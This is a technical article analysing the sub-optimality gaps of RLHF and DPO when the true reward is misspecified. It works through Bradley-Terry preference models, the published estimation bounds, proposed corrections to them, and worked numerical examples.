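# The sub-optimality gap of RLHF and DPO when the true reward lies outside the model class

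## Two ways to learn a policy from comparisons

Preference learning trains a model on judgments of the form "this response is better than that one". Developers of language models use it after the initial training on large bodies of text, partly because relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma et al., *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Given a prompt $x$, such as a question or a forum post to summarize, the model produces a response $y$. Its policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\mu$, normally a model already fine-tuned on good examples, and uses the comparisons to shift probability towards the responses that people prefer.

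Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its usual two-stage form, first fits a reward model, which is a function that scores responses, and then optimises the policy against those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage, with no separate reward model. In theory the two methods have the same optimum, but they can produce different policies when the models are too simple to represent what the raters prefer, which is the case in dispute.

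### Where the comparisons come from

Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise choice. Each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes, and the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Two summaries with equal true rewards each win 50% of the time. If their true rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, the difference is 0.5, and raters pick the better summary about 62% of the time.

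The
 probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same amount to both rewards, even an amount that depends on the prompt, leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. The reward's scale does affect the probability. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) restricts the true reward to the interval from 0 to 1, so under the formula above, no response can be preferred to another more than $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of the time. If raters agree 95% of the time, the reward difference is about 2.9, so anyone applying the paper's bounds to such data has to widen the range first.

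### RLHF: first a reward, then a policy

The data are $n$ comparisons, each with a prompt $x_i$, a preferred response $y_i^w$ and a rejected response $y_i^l$. Stage one is maximum likelihood: among the available reward functions, choose the one that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise,

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\; -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)-r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

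This is logistic regression on reward differences. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum when the preferred response's candidate reward is one unit higher than the other response's, and 1.31 when it is one unit lower.

Stage two takes the fitted reward $\hat r$ and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right].$$

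The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\mu$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on responses that are rare under $\mu$. The temperature $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\mu$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

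In practice, developers solve stage two with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), because they cannot differentiate through the discrete choice of words. In their main comparison, Nika and colleagues assume an oracle that solves every optimisation problem exactly, so any remaining error comes from the data, the penalty or the models.

### DPO: the reward inside the policy

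The derivation of DPO starts from stage two of RLHF, with the true reward in place of the fitted one. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r^*(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

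The first term on the right does not involve $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$, the regularised optimal policy. If the reference policy gives 50% to each of the two summaries with rewards 0.9 and 0.4, then at $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy's odds in favour of the better one are $e^{0.5/0.5}\approx 2.7$ to 1, a probability of 73%. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are 148 to 1.

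The formula for $\pi^*$ also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

This would be of little use by itself, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute for text. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

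$$P(y\text{ beats }y'\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

The two summaries confirm it: with $\beta=0.5$, half the logarithm of the odds 2.7 is 0.5, the reward difference at the start. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and again maximises the likelihood of the recorded comparisons:

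$$\min_\theta\; -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

This is the stage-one loss of RLHF with the reward replaced by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as an implicit reward. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats DPO as maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward differences expressed through the policy. The loss depends on how the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed relative to $\mu$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses can lose probability while that ratio shifts toward the preferred response. A low loss on the comparisons therefore does not guarantee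 good generated text.

RLHF and DPO also use the temperature $\beta$ at different stages. RLHF fits the reward without $\beta$, so a developer can change it afterwards and keep the same $\hat r$. DPO uses $\beta$ when fitting the policy, so changing it requires fitting the policy again.

RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy can be any distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress the second condition in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The closed form for $\pi^*$ comes from maximising over all distributions, but a language model has far fewer weights than there are pairs of prompts and responses. The rewards that the model's policies can represent form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards, and the true reward will typically lie off it.

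### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

To quantify that observation, Nika and colleagues use two simple model classes. Both rely on features, which are numbers computed from a prompt and a response, such as length or the share of the prompt's key terms that the response repeats.

- The linear reward class contains the functions $r_\omega(x,y)=\omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d_R$ reward features and $\omega$ holds one weight for each. The weights have norm at most $F$ and the rewards stay between 0 and 1.
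- The log-linear policy class contains the policies $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$, where $\psi$ lists $d_P$ policy features and $\theta$ has norm at most $B$.

A reward or a policy is realisable when its class contains it. Otherwise the class is misspecified, and even unlimited data cannot produce an exact fit.

Suppose a prompt has three candidate summaries, short, medium and long, and the only reward feature is length, scaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. Raters like the medium summary best, and the true rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0. Any reward linear in length changes by the same amount from short to medium as from medium to long, but the true reward rises by 0.6 and then falls by 0.6, so no weight on length can fit both changes. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, their preference for medium over short raises the fitted weight exactly as much as their preference for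 medium over long lowers it, and with unlimited data the maximum-likelihood weight is zero. RLHF would then score the three summaries equally and return the reference policy unchanged, although raters prefer the medium summary to either of the others 65% of the time.

Adding the square of the length as a second feature fixes this, since $2.4\times\text{length}-2.4\times\text{length}^2$ gives 0, 0.6 and 0. This reward is curved in length but still linear in the weights, which is what "linear" means here. Whether a reward is realisable therefore depends on the choice of features as much as on the raters.

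The same reasoning carries over to DPO. If the reference policy is itself log-linear with weights $\theta_\mu$, the implicit reward of a log-linear policy is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)^\top\psi(x,y)+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and drops out of every comparison. DPO with log-linear policies therefore also fits a linear reward, using the policy features $\psi$ in place of $\phi$. (For a general reference policy, the argument of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss is $\beta\theta^\top(\psi(x,y^w)-\psi(x,y^l))-\beta\log(\mu(y^w\mid x)/\mu(y^l\mid x))$. Nika and colleagues print the second term without its factor $\beta$, which matters to anyone who checks their algebra.)

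The policy $\pi^*$ is log-linear when the true reward is linear in $\phi$, the reference policy is log-linear, and the policy features can reproduce every reward feature. But its weights grow like $1/\beta$, so a fixed bound $B$ on the weights can still exclude it from the policy class when the temperature $\beta$ is small enough.

The two feature lists can differ, so one class can be adequate while the other is not. Suppose the reward model uses only length, the policy uses length and its square, and the reference policy is uniform. Then $r^*$ lies outside the reward class and $\pi^*$ lies inside the policy class (for a large enough $B$), so stage one of RLHF is misspecified and DPO is not. Swapping the lists makes the reward fit exact, but neither method can return $\pi^*$, because both must choose among policies that depend only on length. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference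 Learning* (2025) makes the relative capacities of the two classes central to its comparison of RLHF and DPO.

### Preferences that no reward explains

In the example of the three summaries, a true reward exists but the features cannot express it. A separate failure occurs when no reward function, however complex, matches the raters' preferences. Wills and colleagues give an exact test for this using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference in their rewards, so for any three responses the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero.

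No reward can fit circular preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences with a consistent ranking can also be impossible to fit. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1 for each pair. The model treats log-odds as differences in reward, so they add, and A must beat C with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. If raters choose A over C only 80% of the time, the ranking is still consistent, but no reward fits all three probabilities, however many features it uses.

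Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that RLHF and DPO both depend on replacing pairwise preferences with rewards for single responses. In their extreme case, raters always prefer one response to another. The reward difference must then be infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$.

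The dispute over RLHF and DPO concerns the milder case, where the Bradley-Terry model holds for some reward $r^*$ but $r^*$ is not linear in the reward features.

### The claim in dispute

Nika and colleagues (ICML 2024) measured each method by its sub-optimality gap, the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. They assumed that some linear reward is within $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of $r^*$ on every prompt and response, and concluded that RLHF then has an extra error that more comparisons do not reduce. They also concluded that the corresponding error for DPO vanishes if $\beta$ is suitably chosen to shrink as the data grow. They attributed the difference to RLHF's reliance on a reward model, which DPO does not need. But the implicit reward of a log-linear policy is also linear, so it is not obvious that DPO avoids the problem.

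A developer who accepts the conclusion has reason to choose DPO whenever the reward features look inadequate, and to work on tuning $\beta$ instead of improving the reward model. If the conclusion is wrong, the developer may be left with an error that no choice of $\beta$ removes, and may have given up RLHF, where a richer reward model would have reduced that error.

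## Bounding the estimation error

If the true reward $r^*$ and the regularised optimal policy $\pi^*$ are both realisable and optimisation is exact, a learned policy can be sub-optimal for only two reasons. The data contain finitely many comparisons, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to $\mu$ even when a more distant policy would achieve higher reward.

To separate these effects, let $V(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy, and let $\mathcal V(\pi)=V(\pi)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)$ be its regularised value, with the divergence averaged over prompts. The sub-optimality gap then splits into

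$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathcal V(\pi^*)-\mathcal V(\pi)}_{\mathcal G(\pi)}+D(\pi).$$

The regularised gap $\mathcal G(\pi)$ is the shortfall on reward minus KL penalty. The regularisation bias $D(\pi)$ is the rest, and it is at most $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}\|\mu)$, where $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the policy with the highest expected true reward. With adequate classes, $\mathcal G$ consists entirely of estimation error, the loss due to having finitely many comparisons. If a class is too small, $\mathcal G$ can also contain approximation error, the loss that remains even with unlimited comparisons. The identity behind the DPO derivation also gives $\mathcal G$ an exact form:

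$$\mathcal G(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

### The published bounds

Nika and colleagues bound this quantity for each method. For the RLHF policy $\hat\pi$, their Theorem 4.1 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)=\Theta\left(\Lambda_R\left[\lambda F^2+\frac{d_R+\log(6/\delta)}{n\,S_R^2}\right]^{1/2}\right).$$

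For the DPO policy $\tilde\pi$, Theorem 4.2 gives

$$\mathcal G(\tilde\pi)=\Theta\left(\Lambda_P\left[\beta\lambda B^2+\frac{d_P+1}{\beta n}\right]\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the expression bounds the worst case from above and below, up to constant factors. Theorem 4.2 also assumes that the reference policy is log-linear, that the policy features can reproduce the reward features, and that $n$ exceeds a threshold that rises as $\beta$ falls. The small number $\lambda>0$ keeps a matrix invertible. If $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/n$ while $\beta$ stays fixed, its terms do not change the rates, which are $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, each multiplied by a coverage factor.

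The constant $S_R=1/(2+e^{-2F}+e^{2F})$ is the slope of the sigmoid at a reward difference of $2F$, the largest that the norm bounds allow. It appears in the bound because a comparison between two very unequal responses nearly always has the same outcome, so it provides little information about the size of the difference. The factor $1/S_R$ is 9.5 for $F=1$ and 405 for $F=3$, so it can easily have a larger effect than the dimension. But rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. Using the slope at a difference of 1, which is about 0.2, would reduce the factor to about 5 for any $F$.

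The coverage factors measure how well the compared responses span the feature space. For RLHF,

$$\Lambda_R=\big\|(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big\|_2,\qquad \Sigma_R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top,\qquad \Delta\phi_i=\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l),$$

and $\Lambda_P$ is the same quantity for the policy features $\psi$. Up to $\lambda$, the coverage factor is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_R$, so the direction in which the compared responses differ least determines it. Take two uncorrelated features, length and number of citations, whose squared differences within pairs average 0.25 and 0.01. The coverage factor is $1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$, entirely because of the citations. If the paired responses always have equally many citations, the factor becomes $1/\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda=1/n$ it grows like $\sqrt n$, and the RLHF bound no longer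 falls as comparisons accumulate.

The coverage factors also implicitly depend on dimension. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_R$ add up to at most 4. The smallest of the $d_R$ eigenvalues is then at most $4/d_R$, so $\Lambda_R$ is at least about $\sqrt{d_R}/2$. Even with ideal coverage, the RLHF bound grows like $d_R/\sqrt n$, faster than the quoted $\sqrt{d_R/n}$.

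### Deriving the RLHF bound

The proof for RLHF compares four values. Write $\mathcal V_r$ for the regularised value under a reward function $r$. Adding and subtracting values under the fitted reward $\hat r$ gives

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)=\big[\mathcal V_{r^*}(\pi^*)-\mathcal V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\mathcal V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-\mathcal V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\mathcal V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-\mathcal V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

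The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat r$. (Nika and colleagues let stage two see only sampled prompts, and so add a term of order $\sqrt{\log(6/\delta)/n}$. But if the class contains the exact optimum for $\hat r$, that policy is best at every prompt separately, and an oracle that returns it pays nothing for the sampling.) In each of the other brackets the policy is the same on both sides, so the KL penalties cancel, which leaves

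$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le \mathbb E_x\sum_y\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)-\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big)\big(r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)\big).$$

For linear rewards, the right-hand side is the inner product of the weight error $\omega^*-\hat\omega$ and the difference between the two policies' average features. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds it by the product of the weight error's norm under $\Sigma_R+\lambda I$ and the feature difference's norm under $(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1}$. The feature difference has Euclidean norm at most 2, so its norm under the inverse is at most $2\Lambda_R$.

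The weight error needs a statistical result, which Nika and colleagues take from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. There the maximum-likelihood weights satisfy

$$\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma_R}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the norm is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over the compared pairs. Multiplying the two factors gives the RLHF rate.

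### Deriving the DPO bound

For DPO the proof starts from the exact form of $\mathcal G$. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of $\pi^*$, let $\tilde\theta$ be the fitted weights, and define $A(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\log\sum_y e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}$, the average logarithm of the normalising constant. Inserting log-linear policies into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathcal G(\tilde\pi)=\beta\Big[A(\theta^*)-A(\tilde\theta)-\nabla A(\tilde\theta)^\top(\theta^*-\tilde\theta)\Big],$$

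since the gradient of $A$ is the average feature vector under the policy. The bracket is the error of a straight-line approximation to $A$, so only the curvature of $A$ contributes. Nika and colleagues show that the curvature is at most 2, and hence $\mathcal G(\tilde\pi)\le\beta\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$. For the lower bound they choose features for which the curvature is also bounded away from zero.

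We still need to bound the weight error. The DPO loss is a logistic regression with coefficients $\beta\theta$, and logistic regression estimates its coefficients with squared error of order $d_P/n$. The squared error in $\theta$ is therefore of order $d_P/(\beta^2 n)$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $d_P/(\beta n)$. For this step, Nika and colleagues quote a supporting result, their Theorem J.7, which gives $d/(\beta n)$ for the squared weight error. That would make the final rate independent of $\beta$. The rate in their Theorem 4.2 is correct, so the mistake appears to be in Theorem J.7.

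The coverage factor in Theorem 4.2 is also wrong. Converting the error on the compared pairs into ordinary squared length introduces a factor of $\|(\Sigma_P+\lambda I)^{-1}\|_2$, which is $\Lambda_P^2$, but the theorem uses $\Lambda_P$. With 100 policy features, $\Lambda_P$ is at least 5, so the corrected bound is at least five times as large.

### Choosing the temperature for DPO

A small $\beta$ reduces the regularisation bias but enlarges the DPO estimation bound. Write $K=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}\|\mu)$. The quantity to minimise is roughly

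$$\beta K+\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/(Kn)}$ and a minimum of $2\sqrt{K d_P/n}$. Nika and colleagues treat $K$ as a constant and recommend $\beta=\Theta(\sqrt{d_P/n})$.

Take $d_R=10$, $d_P=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, with $K=1$ and all other constants dropped.

| $\beta$ | bias $\beta K$ | DPO estimation term $d_P/(\beta n)$ | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
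| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The bound is smallest at $\beta=0.1$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound at $\beta=0.01$ gives no information. Assuming $K=1$ is optimistic. If one of 1,000 equally likely responses is best, then $K=\log 1000\approx 6.9$, the best $\beta$ falls to about 0.04, and the minimum of the bound rises to 0.53.

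The RLHF estimation term is $\sqrt{10/10{,}000}\approx 0.03$ at every temperature. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF can effectively set $\beta=0$ and remove the regularisation bias. That would leave 0.03 for RLHF, compared with 0.20 for DPO.

That advice is only safe with good coverage. At $\beta=0$ the policy always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, and Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which this greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size above one. It fails because the fitted rewards of rarely compared responses can be far too high. Zhu and colleagues correct for this with pessimism, which lowers the scores of poorly represented responses before choosing and restores the $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ rate under a coverage assumption. In the bound of Nika and colleagues, the same problem appears as a $\Lambda_R$ that grows with $n$.

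### Are the rates really different?

In theory, the DPO error falls like $1/n$ for fixed $\beta$, and the RLHF error only like $1/\sqrt n$. Nika and colleagues infer that DPO does better for large samples when the dimensions are equal.

A simple case in which RLHF and DPO return the same policy contradicts this. Suppose both methods use the same features, $\phi=\psi$, the reference policy is uniform, and the weight bounds match, with $F=\beta B$. The implicit reward of DPO is then $\beta\theta^\top\phi$, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting $\omega=\beta\theta$ turns one loss into the other, so the fits satisfy $\hat\omega=\beta\tilde\theta$. Stage two of RLHF then returns the policy proportional to $e^{\hat\omega^\top\phi/\beta}=e^{\tilde\theta^\top\phi}$, which is the DPO policy. This argument ignores the extra restriction of the reward class to values between 0 and 1. *Understanding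 the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* likewise finds no difference in sample complexity when linear rewards and log-linear policies share their features.

With $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.5$, the DPO rate is 0.002 and the RLHF rate is 0.03, so they cannot both describe the size of the same policy's sub-optimality gap.

The looseness is in the RLHF proof, at the product of a policy difference and a reward difference. The proof bounds the policy difference by a constant, but this difference exists only because the fitted reward is wrong, and it shrinks as the reward improves. Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the reward error. The RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi^*e^{e/\beta}$, and the policies $\pi_t\propto\pi^*e^{te/\beta}$ lead from $\pi^*$ at $t=0$ to $\hat\pi$ at $t=1$. Writing the KL divergence as an integral along this path gives

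$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_x\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big(e(x,y)\big)\,dt.$$

If the reward error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the variance is at most $\varepsilon^2$, and hence

$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The regularised gap is therefore second order in the reward error. Since $\pi^*$ maximises the regularised value, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on that value.

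The two summaries have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.4. With $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, overestimating the reward difference by 0.1 lowers the regularised value by 0.0018. Overestimating the difference by 0.2 lowers the value by 0.0069, nearly four times as much.

For linear rewards the variance is at most $\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_2^2$. Together with the result of Zhu and colleagues, and with $S_R$ dropped, this gives an RLHF bound of order $\Lambda_R^2 d_R/(\beta n)$, the same form as the corrected DPO bound. The original bound also remains valid, so the smaller of the two applies:

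$$\mathcal G(\hat\pi)\lesssim\min\left\{\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\ \frac{\Lambda_R^2 d_R}{\beta n}\right\}.$$

In Theorem 4.1, Nika and colleagues claim a matching lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, which would rule out the faster rate. They take it from Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues, who study a problem without a KL penalty. As Nika and colleagues quote it, the theorem gives a lower bound on $V(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})-V(\pi)$ for the best possible learner on the worst problem. This difference is the full gap $G$, which includes the regularisation bias, so a large $G$ does not imply a large $\mathcal G$. The bound also applies to every method of learning from the comparisons, including DPO, so it cannot distinguish between the methods. Nika and colleagues also set the reference policy equal to the optimal one, so a learner can return the reference policy unchanged and have zero gap.

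Independent work supports the fast rate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, ask how many rounds of feedback a learner needs to bring the regularised gap below $\epsilon$. Earlier analyses of the KL-regularised problem gave a number of order $1/\epsilon^2$. They prove that order $1/\epsilon$ is enough when $\epsilon$ is small. Their lower bound, for a learner that observes numerical rewards, is

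$$\Omega\left(\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\epsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2}\right\}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within $\epsilon$. For linear rewards, $\log N$ is proportional to the number of features, up to a logarithm. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives the two rates $d/(\beta n)$ and $\sqrt{d/n}$ again, now as two regimes of one bound. They cross at $\epsilon=\beta$, or at about $d/\beta^2$ comparisons. With 10 features and $\beta=0.1$, the fast rate takes over after roughly 1,000.

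The matching upper bound of Zhao and colleagues applies to a learner that collects new feedback during training, while Nika and colleagues fix the dataset in advance. Collecting new data also makes coverage an additive requirement of order $D_0^2\log N/\beta^2$ samples instead of a factor that multiplies the whole rate. Here $D_0$ is the coverage coefficient of Zhao and colleagues.

The shared-feature case corrects the picture of DPO as well. There the two policies coincide at every $\beta$, so the RLHF bound of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, which does not involve $\beta$, must hold for DPO too. More generally, DPO estimates the coefficients $\beta\theta$, and their error does not grow as $\beta$ shrinks. The estimation term of 1.00 at $\beta=0.01$ in the table can therefore be replaced by $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$, and the total falls from 1.01 to 0.11. The blow-up at small $\beta$ is a property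 of the published bound. The real obstacle is the norm bound $B$, which has to grow like $1/\beta$ to keep $\pi^*$ in the policy class. The choice $\beta\approx\sqrt{d_P/n}$ remains reasonable, since for $K=1$ it is within a factor of two of the best total, but estimation error does not require it. (When $\pi^*$ is outside the policy class, $\beta$ affects the approximation error too.)

Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF has the smaller gap when there are fewer comparisons than features. But $\sqrt{d/n}$ is then above 1, as is $d/(\beta n)$ for any $\beta$ below 1. Both bounds exceed the largest possible loss, so comparing them does not show which method has the smaller gap.

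The real differences are therefore the number of features and the coverage. With 10 reward features, 100 policy features and $\beta=0.1$, the fast rates are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. RLHF does better here because it estimates fewer weights, but DPO can match it for log-linear policies over whole responses. A developer who knows the 10 reward features can restrict DPO to policies that differ from $\mu$ only along those features, so that it also estimates 10 weights.

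### Inexact optimisation and longer decisions

Without an oracle, optimisation error adds to the estimation error. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, Nika and colleagues bound the squared weight error by order $(1-1/n)^t$ for the reward model and $\frac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$ for DPO. RLHF also has a policy-optimisation error of order $e^{-t}/\beta$. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, the bound shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps for the reward model and every 100,000 for DPO. These figures are probably pessimistic, since the curvature of an averaged loss does not shrink with $n$ when coverage is good. Nika and colleagues also extend the exact-optimisation bounds to deterministic Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to a known next state and raters compare whole trajectories. The rates keep the same form, with the dimension of the state-action frequencies in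 place of $d_P$. They expect a simple reward to need a complicated policy in this setting, which would favour RLHF.

### An advantage that survives equal dimensions

When a language model writes, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the text so far is the state. A reward model can score the finished response, but a policy has to assign a probability to each token before the rest of the response exists.

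Consider a response of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. Summing $\pi^*(a,b)$ over the second token gives the optimal probability of the first:

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\mu(a)\,e^{q^*(a)/\beta},\qquad q^*(a)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{b\sim\mu(\cdot\mid a)}\,e^{r^*(a,b)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is a sum $s(a)+u(a,b)$, then

$$q^*(a)=s(a)+v^*(a),\qquad v^*(a)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{b\sim\mu(\cdot\mid a)}\,e^{u(a,b)/\beta}.$$

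The term $v^*$ is a value function: it measures how promising a first token is, given how the reference policy tends to continue.

Suppose the first token can be $A$ or $B$, both with reward 0, and the second token has reward 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The reference policy $\mu$ picks a good second token 50% of the time after $A$ and 5% of the time after $B$. With $\beta=0.5$, the values of $A$ and $B$ are 0.72 and 0.14, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of $A$ over $B$ by 3.2 relative to $\mu$. A reward model can give both $A$ and $B$ a weight of zero, but the DPO policy has to learn the factor of 3.2 from comparisons, even though that factor depends on how $\mu$ continues as much as on the reward.

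*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves this for a two-token task in which the reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The construction fixes the second-token weights at their true value for both methods, so each method has $d$ first-token weights to estimate. The reward weights are sparse (most are zero), but the policy weights are dense because they must also encode $v^*$.

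Theorem 10 measures the average squared error of reward differences over the compared pairs. A reward model restricted to $k$ non-zero weights reaches an error of order $k\log d/n$. For DPO, maximum likelihood reaches order $d/n$, and no estimator can improve on that order once $n$ is at least about $d^2$. With $d=100$, $k=5$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.0023 for the reward model and 0.01 for DPO.

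The advantage depends on using the sparsity. Ordinary maximum likelihood for the reward, as in standard RLHF, also has an error of order $d/n$. Finding the best $k$ features is a hard search problem in general, so the paper adds a computationally efficient estimator that penalises the absolute size of the weights. Its error bound is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.05 in the example, which is worse than DPO. This bound falls below $d/n$ only when $n$ is smaller than $d^2/(k\log d)$, but the lower bound for DPO needs $n$ of at least about $d^2$. The theorem therefore does not prove a separation between DPO and the efficient estimator.

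Even with the ideal estimator, the gain can be modest. The paper cites evidence that a reward model can be effective using 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If it uses 5%, the ratio $d/(k\log d)$, ignoring constants, is 4.3 for 100 features and 2.4 for 4,096.

Theorem 11 extends the result to the regularised gap of the policies. The upper bound for RLHF with $k$ non-zero weights is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}\cdot\sqrt d$, and the lower bound for DPO is of order $d^2/n$, again for $n$ of at least about $d^2$. The DPO bound is larger only when $n$ is below $d^3/(k\log d)$. For $d=100$ and $k=5$, the theorem therefore proves RLHF better only between 10,000 and about 43,000 comparisons. The upper limit is probably due to the proof, in which the RLHF bound is of first order in the reward error. The second-order argument would give about $d\,k\log d/n$, which stays below $d^2/n$ for any number of comparisons.

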